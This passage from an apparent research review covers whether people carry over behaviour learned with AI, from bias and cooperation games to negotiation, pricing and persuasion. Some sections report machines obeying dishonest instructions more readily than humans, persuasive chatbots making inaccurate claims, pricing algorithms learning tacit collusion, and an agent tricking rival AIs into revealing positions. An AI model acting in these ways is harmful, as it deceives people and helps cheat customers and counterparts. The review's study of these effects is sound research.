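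The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a network can't find a reliable pattern in the faces, it can be right slightly more often by favouring the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every group as "more sad".

A new set of participants then judged faces, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, gradually became more biased. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before the network was introduced and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks with it. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

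Part of the effect came from knowing that the answers were an AI's. People who disagreed with the network changed their answer 33% of the time when they knew it was an AI, but 17% of the time when the researchers told them it was another person. Participants who thought the network was a person still became more biased, though less so.

In this task, the AI was present throughout, and participants may have been adjusting to a partner they expected to hear from again. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments tested people after they had stopped seeing the AI's output. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no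 such rise. Participants were retested soon after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot did not examine how long the effect lasted.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested carryover more directly by taking away an AI's suggestions. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. Some of them first worked with a simulated AI that suggested a diagnosis, which was always wrong for samples that were 40% dark and 60% light. In the second of three experiments, participants with the AI misjudged 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. Once the AI was gone, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the others. They also leaned towards the diagnosis the AI had wrongly suggested when samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, a type they had never seen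 with the AI.

In that experiment, 58% of the people who worked with the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice, yet as a group they kept making the same errors when they later worked without it.

Warnings seem to help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and told others nothing about its accuracy. While using the AI, the warned students misjudged 13% of the critical samples and the unwarned students misjudged 29%. Once the AI was gone, the rates were 7% and 19%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the mistakes people carried over, but people who had used the AI still made more mistakes than people who never had.

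None of these experiments included a second learner, so they don't show whether people pass an AI's mistakes on. In the puzzle experiment, a mistake would have lowered a player's score, and most learners would have chosen somebody else to learn from. Learners who can't see scores can't avoid mistakes this way. A researcher could test whether the mistakes spread by starting a chain with people who had picked up the AI's errors and hiding the correct diagnoses from everyone who followed.

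## Cooperation and fairness after playing with AI

Cooperating and being fair require people to decide what they owe one another. Economists study these decisions with simple games, played for real money, in which a selfish choice can benefit one player at another's expense. Many of these experiments now include a program as one of the players, but most don't test whether playing with it changes how participants treat people afterward.

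### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the same players meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish what the other did last time.

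The public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot, creates the same problem for a group. In a game with four players who start with 100 tokens each, the researchers might multiply the pot by 1.5 and divide it equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 150 tokens. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute all of theirs, she ends up with 212.5 and they end up with 112.5 each.

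In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, giving up 10 cents to deny the other player 90.

### The machine penalty

People tend to cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. This "machine penalty" is hard to measure because programs also play differently from people. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separated the effect of what people believed about their partner from the effect of how the partner played. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or a program that learned as it played, and told about half of them the truth about their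 partner and the rest the opposite. The program rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with humans, mostly because cooperation between humans declined over time. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a program, which cancelled out the program's advantage when people knew they were playing with one.

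The penalty persisted after dozens of rounds. The researchers told another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the program as a human, but the advice barely changed their behavior, and the penalty remained.

The penalty also affected people whom the researchers had described as programs. Someone who mistakes a person for a machine may therefore treat that person worse without having acquired a new habit. Being unsure may not have this effect. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT decided for their partner, people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games. This harm did not appear when they did not know whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT.

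Later experiments suggest that the penalty depends on who is playing and how the machine behaves. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, each of whom made a single decision. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese cooperated equally with both. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. They cooperated as much with AI agents that acted fairly as they did with other people, even though they knew which partners were AI. They cooperated less with agents that acted selfishly and with those that almost always cooperated, perhaps because unconditional generosity made an agent look easy to exploit.

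People may also cooperate less with a machine because nobody suffers when it loses. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reports that most participants stopped caring about a machine partner's payoff when no person would receive it. That could also explain why people sometimes tolerate unfairness from a machine. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), people made more economically rational choices in the ultimatum game when they thought their opponent was AI. The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* reports that they were more willing to accept 10 cents out of a dollar from an AI than from a human.

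### Separate rules or a selfish habit

The machine penalty could keep people from carrying habits they learn with machines into their dealings with each other. People who cooperate less with a machine because it has no feelings and no one receives its winnings don't have those reasons to cooperate less with a person. They may keep separate rules for machines and people, as they do for playing poker and lending money to friends.

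Playing with AI could also spread selfish habits. Mutzner and colleagues discuss the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people often cooperate by intuition and form this intuition in everyday life. Someone who spends several hours a week with AI partners they can safely exploit might come to defect by intuition, even with humans.

The penalty experiments don't show which of these happens, because they measure only how people treat their current partner and don't test carryover. They do show that believing a partner is a machine influences behaviour.

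A better design comes from *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, a study of whether people can learn ideas of fairness from others. Participants responded to ultimatum offers that supposedly came from a series of strangers, went through a learning phase, and then responded to more offers from strangers. The strangers had no connection with the learning phase, so a change in how participants responded to them would show that participants had carried something over from that phase. An experiment on AI could put an AI agent in the learning phase for some participants and a person for others. Several experiments described below do part of this, but none does all of it.

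### Cars that swerve by themselves

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied a situation in which people usually take turns. Two people drove small robotic cars over the internet from opposite ends of a single road, each watching through a camera on their car. Each pair played ten rounds. A driver could earn up to $1.50 per round, depending on how quickly the car reached the far end. Leaving the road avoided a collision but cut the car's speed by 75%.

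This is a version of the game of chicken. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 points and swerving loses a driver 4. If one driver swerves, that driver gets 6 and the other gets 10. If neither swerves, they crash and get nothing. Two drivers who take turns swerving earn 16 points each over two rounds, compared with 12 if both swerve every time.

Some of the cars had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment to avoid a head-on collision. If the automatic swerve loses each driver only 1 point, two drivers who both go straight get 9 each. Going straight is then better whatever the other driver does, so neither has a reason to give way. Other cars had automatic braking, which stopped them once at a fixed distance but left the drivers to decide who should swerve. In half of the pairs in the main experiment, drivers could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

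The researchers counted how many rounds belonged to a sequence in which the drivers took turns giving way:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Messages helped people take turns when they steered manually, but drivers with automatic steering never took turns. They drove faster, sent fewer messages, and had often passed each other before a message could arrive.

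They were partly responding sensibly to new incentives. Among pairs who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned about 65 cents per round, compared with 56 cents for those without assistance. Drivers with automatic steering even earned more than the pairs who took turns. But incentives do not explain the last row of the table. When cars had both kinds of assistance, the automatic swerve cost more than an early manual one, so taking turns would have paid best, but people still rarely did it.

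Earnings also didn't capture everything drivers valued. In a survey after the game, drivers were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of earnings.

To see whether the change would last, Shirado and colleagues gave 15 more pairs automatic steering for five rounds, then told them it was off and had them drive five more. One driver giving way is the first step towards taking turns, but this did not become significantly more common than the researchers would have expected with the steering still on. The drivers' speed and use of messages did not change significantly either. By contrast, another 15 pairs who started without assistance and received it halfway through quickly stopped giving way.

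This is weak evidence of carryover, because people kept driving selfishly after the system that had made it worthwhile was gone. With only 15 pairs, the researchers could easily have missed a partial recovery, and five rounds may not have been enough for a new pattern to develop. Each driver also kept the same partner, who had just driven straight at them five times. They had reason to expect that partner to do it again, and this need not have affected how they would treat anyone else. If the researchers had given everyone a new partner when they switched off the steering, they could have distinguished a general habit from a response to one particular partner.

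The steering system removed the danger that had given drivers a reason to cooperate, which also removed their chance to practise taking turns. They did not learn selfishness by watching a machine. Shirado and colleagues describe the result as a breakdown of norms of reciprocity, but they did not ask drivers what they thought others would or should do.

In a follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 120 pairs drive either robotic cars in a physical space or virtual ones. They found that physical cars encouraged people to communicate and return favours, but that automatic steering more than cancelled this benefit. This makes it more likely that steering assistance reduces how often people give way while it is on, but adds no evidence about how long the change lasts.

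### One bot among three people

In the public goods experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, labelling a group's one bot "human" or "AI" made no detectable difference to how people cooperated. This finding concerns only the label and doesn't show that machines leave norms unchanged. An ordinary statistical test can't establish that a label has no effect, because it may miss a real effect if there are too few participants. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out every effect large enough to matter.

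They chose 5 tokens, or 5% of what each player had, as the smallest effect worth caring about. People in groups with a bot labelled as AI contributed an estimated 0.40 tokens less than those in groups with a bot labelled as human. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in this estimate, was 2.03 tokens. The test asks how many standard errors separate the estimate from each limit:

(−0.40 + 5) / 2.03 ≈ 2.27

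(5 + 0.40) / 2.03 ≈ 2.66

Both numbers are greater than 1.65, the usual cut-off, so the researchers could reject an effect of 5 tokens or more in either direction. With a limit of 3 tokens, the first number would have been 1.28 and the test would have failed. The result therefore depends on the limit, and the researchers did not include the test in the plan they registered before collecting data. The test also covered only contributions, so a larger effect on people's later choices or opinions remains possible.

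Identical results under the two labels would not be evidence about drift either. If ten rounds with any bot made everyone 20 tokens less generous, the difference between the labels would still be zero.

The bot's behaviour is a better test of its influence than its label is, but behaviour also made little difference. Some bots contributed all 100 tokens in every round, some contributed nothing, and some matched the group's previous average. After adjusting for earlier contributions, the researchers estimated that people grouped with a bot that gave nothing contributed about 1 token more than people grouped with one that gave everything (95% confidence interval: 4.5 tokens less to 6.7 more).

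This is probably because players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell which member had been generous or mean. People in an office who see an AI agent's actions under its name might respond quite differently. But in this experiment, people behaved much the same whether they played with the most generous bots or the meanest, so they had learned hardly anything different to carry into another game.

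Participants then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, supposedly with a member of their old group but actually with a program set to cooperate. People who had contributed more to the group were more likely to cooperate, which Mutzner and colleagues interpret as a norm persisting from one game to the next. It could equally mean that generous people are generous in both games. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed to make randomly chosen groups more generous. The bots' strategies could have done this, but they had too little effect.

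Finally, participants rated how socially appropriate it was to contribute 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 tokens. This task follows a method that Krupka and Weber published in 2013. In its original form, people earn money if their rating matches the one that most other participants choose. Someone who sees nothing wrong with contributing nothing, but thinks that others disapprove, therefore does best by rating it as inappropriate. The method is designed to reveal what people believe the shared standard is, rather than their own opinions.

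On a four-point scale of appropriateness, contributing nothing scored 1.3 on average, contributing half scored 3.21, and contributing 75 or 100 tokens scored about 3.45. The researchers also asked participants how much they thought others had contributed and how much others expected them to contribute. The median answers were 40.8 and 45.6 tokens, close to the median actual contribution of 41.0. But the researchers collected these answers only after the game, so there is no earlier measurement to show whether ten rounds with a bot had changed anyone's idea of what was appropriate.

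### Norms that machines display

Some researchers have assumed that people can't learn a social norm by watching a computer. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* relied on this assumption for its comparison group, which predicted a computer's choices instead of observing other people's. The study used appropriateness ratings to detect whether participants had learned a norm from observing other people's choices.

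*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025, reposted 2026) tested whether AI agents could create such a norm by agreeing with one another. The pilot study had 29 participants. Each chose how much of their $5 payment to give to Save the Children, discussed donating with five agents built on GPT-4, and then chose again. Some participants talked with agents whose profiles were similar to their own in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, while the rest talked with agents whose profiles were different.

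After the discussion, average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 among people whose agents resembled them, and from $0.16 to $0.38 among those whose agents differed from them. The second increase could be due to chance. Eight of the 13 people with similar agents gave more, compared with four of the 16 with different agents. People with similar agents also rated donating as more common in the group and the group's approval of it as stronger. One participant wrote that they had felt pressured.

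These ratings cover both expectations that make a norm, but they concern a group of five chatbots. A participant could think that the agents expected a donation without changing her mind about what her neighbours expect. The agents also argued for donating, and their arguments may have led some people to give more. A comparison group that read the same arguments from a single agent would have helped to separate persuasion from pressure to conform. Participants made the second donation immediately after the discussion, and there was no later follow-up. The study therefore shows influence in a very small sample, but it did not test whether people would bring the agents' standard to a discussion with other people.

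The evidence that a machine's influence can last is better for tasks in which people judge something uncertain. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Duderstadt and others, which found that after people learned a social norm from non-human agents, their perception remained altered outside the group where they had learned it. The influence seemed to work mainly through the same mental processes as influence from people.

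That counts as carryover, but "norm" has a looser meaning in this line of research. The research goes back to 1930s experiments in which Muzafer Sherif asked people to judge how far a point of light seemed to move in a dark room. Groups settled on a shared range of estimates, which people then kept to when they were alone. People don't have to give anything up to agree about a light, or feel cheated when someone sees it differently. The result makes it plausible that machines can change what people consider normal, but we can't infer that they would change how much people share or whether they keep promises.

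### Teaching an AI to be fair

The clearest lasting change in fairness came from an experiment in which participants trained an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people respond to offers in the ultimatum game from other participants or an AI. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers. In five studies, these people rejected more unfair offers, at their own expense, to try to teach the AI to be fair. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the sums were between $1 and $6.

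Participants behaved this way even when they could not benefit directly, so the expectation that a fairer AI would later offer them more money does not fully explain their behavior. Treiman, Ho and Kool had reported a similar willingness to give up money a year earlier, in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*.

The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had done the training earlier still rejected more unfair offers than the others. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Participants may instead have remembered how they played before and wanted to be consistent, which would produce the same results. Either way, this is carryover, because something they had started doing because of an AI continued after the reason for it had gone. It is stronger evidence of carryover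 than the 15 pairs of drivers provide.

However, participants already had a standard of fairness, and the thought of teaching it to an AI made them apply it more strictly. They did not learn to reject unfair offers by copying an AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would adopt an AI's own way of bargaining. It also had no second group of learners, so it could not show whether the stricter standard could spread.

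It isn't clear that participants were thinking about the AI's future. WashU quotes Kool suggesting that they may have been "taking the easy way out" by following a natural urge to reject bad offers. A follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, tested this by telling people they were training an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make later. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them more money immediately and taught the AI to accept such offers, which would have helped anyone hoping to profit from making them later. In three experiments, people still rejected the unfair offers.

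## Negotiation and pricing against automated opponents

Walmart uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers. The agents close deals in days that used to take weeks or months, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. A salesperson who bargains with such an agent every month might learn to open with more extreme demands, and then do the same with human buyers. A manager whose agent bargains for her might get used to tactics she would have been ashamed to use in person. Experiments on negotiation and pricing have studied how people act when they deal with or through an agent, but most end before those people face another human.

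### Tough opponents that never lied

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people how they wanted an AI agent to negotiate for them. Participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Ten were deceptive, such as misstating one's goals, hiding one's real limit, or showing anger to win concessions.

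In the main experiment, 190 people rated the tactics, bargained with an agent for ten minutes over how to divide 20 items, and then rated the tactics again. They believed that the agent represented another participant. Tough agents began by demanding nearly everything and gave ground slowly, while fair agents proposed balanced splits. Some agents of each type were polite and others were rude. Politeness made no reliable difference to people's willingness to deceive, but toughness did:

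| Agent's strategy | Average rating of deceptive tactics before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | 4.10 | 4.32 |
| Fair | 4.30 | 3.99 |

The change in willingness to deceive differed significantly between people who negotiated with tough agents and those who negotiated with fair ones. Mell and colleagues write that participants "became more vicious, not less", but the rise after tough agents could easily be due to chance. The evidence that fair agents made people less willing to deceive is stronger. Even the difference between the groups' changes is partly due to chance, because the tough-agent group started 0.20 points lower. After the negotiation, that group was 0.33 points higher, which is only about 1.5 times the standard error of that difference.

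None of the agents lied or withheld information, so if tough agents did make people more willing to deceive, it was not because people copied them. Mell and colleagues think that people were responding to toughness with toughness, and the effect remained after they controlled for the points each person had earned. But participants also thought that another person had chosen the agent's behavior, so a tough agent was evidence of how other participants bargained. An agent that bargains for somebody could therefore change what people expect of one another, even if nobody adopts its tactics.

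Participants gave the second set of ratings straight after the negotiation, and they were rating instructions for an agent. The ratings therefore show, at most, a brief effect on what people would authorise an agent to do. The experiment did not test whether they would deceive somebody in person, or whether a tough human opponent would have had the same effect.

### Acting through an agent

People sometimes behave more fairly when an agent acts for them. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) had 197 people offer another player a share of 20 lottery tickets. They used the ultimatum game and a variant where proposers kept their share even if the other player rejected the offer. People who programmed an agent to make the offer offered 7.22 tickets on average, compared with 6.39 for people who played directly. In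 a second experiment, 198 people responded to offers of only two or three tickets. Those who programmed an agent accepted 39% of these offers, compared with 62% for those who played directly.

However, people offered less when an agent represented the other player (6.34 tickets) than when they dealt with that player directly (7.27). If these effects are additive, they would roughly cancel out once everyone used an agent.

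The agents only carried out choices that people had entered on a form, so AI probably did not cause the greater concern with fairness. In a third experiment, de Melo and colleagues found that people were also more concerned with fairness when they stated their decisions in advance without any agent. Planning for every possible offer seems to make people look for a consistent rule. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* reports a similar effect with self-driving vehicles, which people programmed to cooperate more than they would have as drivers. Its explanation is that selfish short-term rewards are less noticeable to someone writing instructions.

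People seem more accepting of deception when an agent negotiates for them. Mell and colleagues surveyed 741 people, asking half to imagine programming a negotiating agent and half to imagine negotiating for themselves. Deceptive tactics received an average rating of 4.17 in the agent group and 3.86 in the other, and the gap was largest among inexperienced negotiators. Mell and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to excuse a general tactic than an unfair response to a particular offer.

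Vague instructions may also make it easier to ask for dishonesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reported that people asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a broad goal or train it on examples instead of telling it what to do. Köbis and colleagues also found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and that explicit prohibitions usually reduced such compliance but did not end it.

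These findings concern how people act through a machine, which is a poor guide to how they will act without one. In the first two experiments by de Melo and colleagues, each person played one round of each game, either directly or through an agent, so the results can't show whether programming a fair agent makes anyone fairer later. The findings on cheating leave a similar question open about honesty, since someone may delegate a lie because they would be uncomfortable telling it, and remain just as honest in person. The people they deal with would still encounter more dishonesty and might come to expect it.

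### Tactics that work for AI negotiators

A person can learn a bargaining tactic from an AI only if they can notice it and use it themselves. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held to find out what works for AI agents. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer.

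Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth thanked their opponents more, used more positive language and reached more deals, but they tended to get a smaller share of the value from each deal. Agents whose instructions emphasised dominance hedged less, asked more direct questions and got more from the deals they made. The researchers did not assign these styles at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

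The trade-off could mislead someone who hears only about completed deals into copying the cold style. Suppose a warm negotiator reaches a deal in eight of ten attempts and gains $500 per deal, while a cold one reaches a deal in six of ten and gains $600 per deal. If failed attempts gain nothing, the warm negotiator averages $400 per attempt and the cold one $360.

Before bargaining, the best agent overall worked through its goals, its price limits, what its opponent probably wanted and the available strategies. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed, and left opponents with one of the best impressions in the competition. Its instructions also protected this analysis from its opponents, so someone who bargained against it would see its offers and manner but not the preparation behind them. The person it represented would have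 a much better chance of learning from that preparation.

The agent that claimed the most value got other AI agents to reveal their bargaining positions with a trick that would not work on people. It also used a question from the negotiation author Chris Voss, "How am I supposed to do that?", to pressure opponents without making a counteroffer, a tactic anyone could pick up from a transcript.

The useful parts of these strategies came from people. Negotiation teachers have long recommended warmth, preparation and well-chosen questions, and the contestants put such advice into their instructions. These agents could therefore spread good tactics to people who have never read a book on negotiation, but they provide little evidence that AI comes up with tactics of its own. The same manners may also work on human opponents, since Vaccaro and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.54) between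 how people and AI agents rated their experience of a negotiation.

One prize in the competition was access to a course in which people practise negotiating with AI. To judge such a course, researchers would need people's results in later negotiations with humans as well as in the lessons. Practice with chess computers carried over to human opponents, but a negotiator can also learn habits that work only on the practice partner. For example, when time was running out, all the agents used by Mell and colleagues could make a last offer that slightly favoured the human. Someone who practised with them for weeks might learn to wait for that offer, and then lose a deal when a human opponent walked away.

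Better bargaining by one person may also come at another's expense. If a coach teaches buyers to get $500 off a car, sellers lose the $500, and they may hire a coach too. Researchers would need to measure what both sides gained to know whether people had learned to find deals that are better for both sides or only to take a larger share.

### How sellers can keep prices high without agreeing

Sellers can bargain without communicating, by watching each other's prices. In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without an agreement because each expects a price cut to start a price war. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) illustrates this with an experimental market in which two sellers with no production costs offer the same product to 60 customers. Each customer will pay up to 4 and buys one unit from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the sellers share the customers.

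| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 4 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

In a single round, A does better by cutting its price to 3. But suppose there is always a 95% chance of another round, so the market lasts 20 rounds on average. If both sellers stay at 4, A can expect a total of 2,400. If A undercuts B once and both then charge 1 in every later round, A can expect 180 + 19 × 30 = 750. Both sellers therefore have good reason to keep their prices high, and customers pay four times the competitive price.

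Werner trained pricing algorithms by having them play against each other, without instructing them to collude. Pairs of them ended up charging an average of 3.97. The best one learned to charge 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the last round, and to charge 1 otherwise. Under this rule, a seller responds to a price cut by charging 1, then returns to 4 once both sellers have charged 1. The algorithm learned the rule without being shown it, but game theorists already knew it as "win-stay, lose-shift".

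### People who priced against algorithms

Werner then had people play three games in markets with other people or with this algorithm, which no longer learned during the experiment. The average market price was about the same for pairs of people (2.48) as for a person paired with the algorithm (2.61). Werner estimates that by the last game, 61% of people paired with the algorithm always cooperated at the high price, 10% always charged 1, and 29% exploited it. The exploiters undercut the algorithm, charged 1 while it punished them, and undercut it again when it returned to 4. This earned them 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, or 105 on average, less than the 120 they would have earned by cooperating.

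People seem to need to understand an algorithm's rule before they can collude with it. In markets with one person and two algorithms, Werner found that prices were lower when the algorithms used longer, more complicated punishments that a person could not exploit than when they used the simple rule. When two people shared a market with one algorithm, the average price was 1.32, compared with 1.86 among three people, a difference just short of statistical significance. The two people had to settle on the same response to the algorithm and usually failed to do so.

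*Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) reports an experiment with 309 people in markets where three sellers each chose a high or low price. In some markets, one seller was an algorithm. It started with the high price, then chose it every time if both rivals had just done so, half the time if one had, and never if neither had. When people did not know whether an algorithm was present, they began with similar prices in both kinds of market. By the third game, sellers chose the high price 51% of the time in markets with an algorithm, including the algorithm's own choices, and 22% of the time in all-human markets. When people knew whether they were playing with an algorithm, the figures were 38% and 28%, a difference that could be due to chance.

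At the end, Normann and Sternberg asked participants who did not know whether their market had included an algorithm to estimate the probability that it had. The average guess was 58% in all-human markets and 46% in markets with an algorithm. Participants apparently blamed machines for failed cooperation and credited humans with success. Someone who learns to trust competitors by playing with a cooperative algorithm may therefore think they have learned something about people, which could make the lesson more likely to carry over than if they had known its source.

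Neither experiment tested whether people carry what they learn from an algorithm into markets with only humans. Everyone in Werner's study played in only one type of market, and Normann and Sternberg never removed the algorithm from a market that had one. People may have raised their prices only because it was profitable against the algorithm, without adopting its rule of rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. A better test would move people from a market with an algorithm to one with only humans, and compare them with people who had played only with humans.

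People may also choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), some participants could hand over their pricing completely, while others received recommendations they could override. The algorithm colluded better than people when it played against itself. But although participants delegated between 45% and 86% of the time, prices in both groups were lower than when two people competed without the algorithm, and did not rise in later games.

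Werner cites research by Assad and others on German petrol stations, where profit margins in small local markets rose once competing stations adopted pricing algorithms. If algorithms set the prices at competing stations, margins can rise without any manager learning to collude, so higher prices in a real market would not show that people had changed.

### Why bargaining tactics should spread slowly

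These negotiation and pricing experiments follow people who dealt with an AI, but don't track whether others then learned from those people. Such learning is probably slower than in Go, because a negotiator's results are usually private, and even someone who knows the final price may not know how much lower the seller would have gone.

The results are also noisy. Suppose a tactic saves car buyers $200 on average, but savings on individual deals typically differ from that average by $1,000. If one buyer uses the tactic and another doesn't, each would need about 200 deals before the expected difference between their averages was twice its standard error. Few people buy that many cars, whereas a Go player can use an engine to evaluate a move in seconds.

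Copying whoever earns the most could lead people away from a tactic that benefits firms as a group. In the markets Normann and Sternberg studied, the algorithm raised average profits, but the firms that used it earned less than their rivals because it risked charging a high price first. A newcomer who looked at only one market would have copied a rival, since seeing the algorithm's advantage required comparing several markets.

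Companies that negotiate through AI agents can make such comparisons much more easily than individuals can. Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 simulated negotiations per agent were usually enough to identify a consistent winner. A company with thousands of recorded negotiations could find out which tactics work and teach them to its human staff. Its competitors would probably learn those tactics more slowly, since they would see only their own negotiations with the company.

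## Whether people pick up persuasion tactics from AI

Suppose a woman who wants the council to ban through traffic from her street rehearses the argument with a chatbot for a few evenings. If she notices how it deals with objections and later uses the same approach to win over a neighbour without its help, she has picked up a persuasion tactic from AI. She hasn't if the chatbot only writes her letter to the council, and neither has a neighbour who opposes the ban and changes his mind after asking a chatbot about it.

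Most research on AI and persuasion concerns changed opinions and AI-written arguments. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). But neither a changed opinion nor an AI-written argument necessarily shows that someone has learned a persuasion tactic. People can change their minds without noticing what persuaded them, and someone who sends a letter written by AI may argue no better in person.

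### What makes chatbots persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each chat with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive.

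The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, whereas tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points in total. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions tested. However, the researchers varied the models' instructions rather than the number of claims, so models told to use evidence may also have differed in tone or organisation.

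Persuasive models were often less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

A later study by some of the same researchers found that facts matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, chatting with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing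 by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for getting people to plan how they would act and 23.7 for combining all the strategies. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause and needed only prompting to act.

### Which tactics a person could copy

An AI's tactic can last among people only if they can learn it. A campaigner could immediately start getting supporters to plan when to sign a petition, since this takes only a sentence or two. But the researchers took their strategies from published work on persuasion, so a chatbot that used them would be spreading human tactics.

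Sounding certain is also easy to copy. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued for one of two answers. They chose that answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. Claude may have been more persuasive partly because it used words like "completely" and "totally" more often. This probably doesn't explain AI persuasion in general, because in the later and larger set of experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaders used fewer such words than humans and were still more persuasive.

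A large supply of relevant facts is much harder to copy. In those experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. At that pace, a debater would need almost an hour to write the roughly 1,900 words the AI would produce in six or seven replies, but conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A person can memorise a short list of arguments about one policy, but can't produce dozens of facts to suit whatever a stranger says.

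Knowing a good tactic may not be enough either. The same researchers compared an AI with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The AI's main instruction was to explain what a donation would achieve, a tactic fundraisers already know. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the AI increased donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

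### Debaters who trained with the AI that beat them

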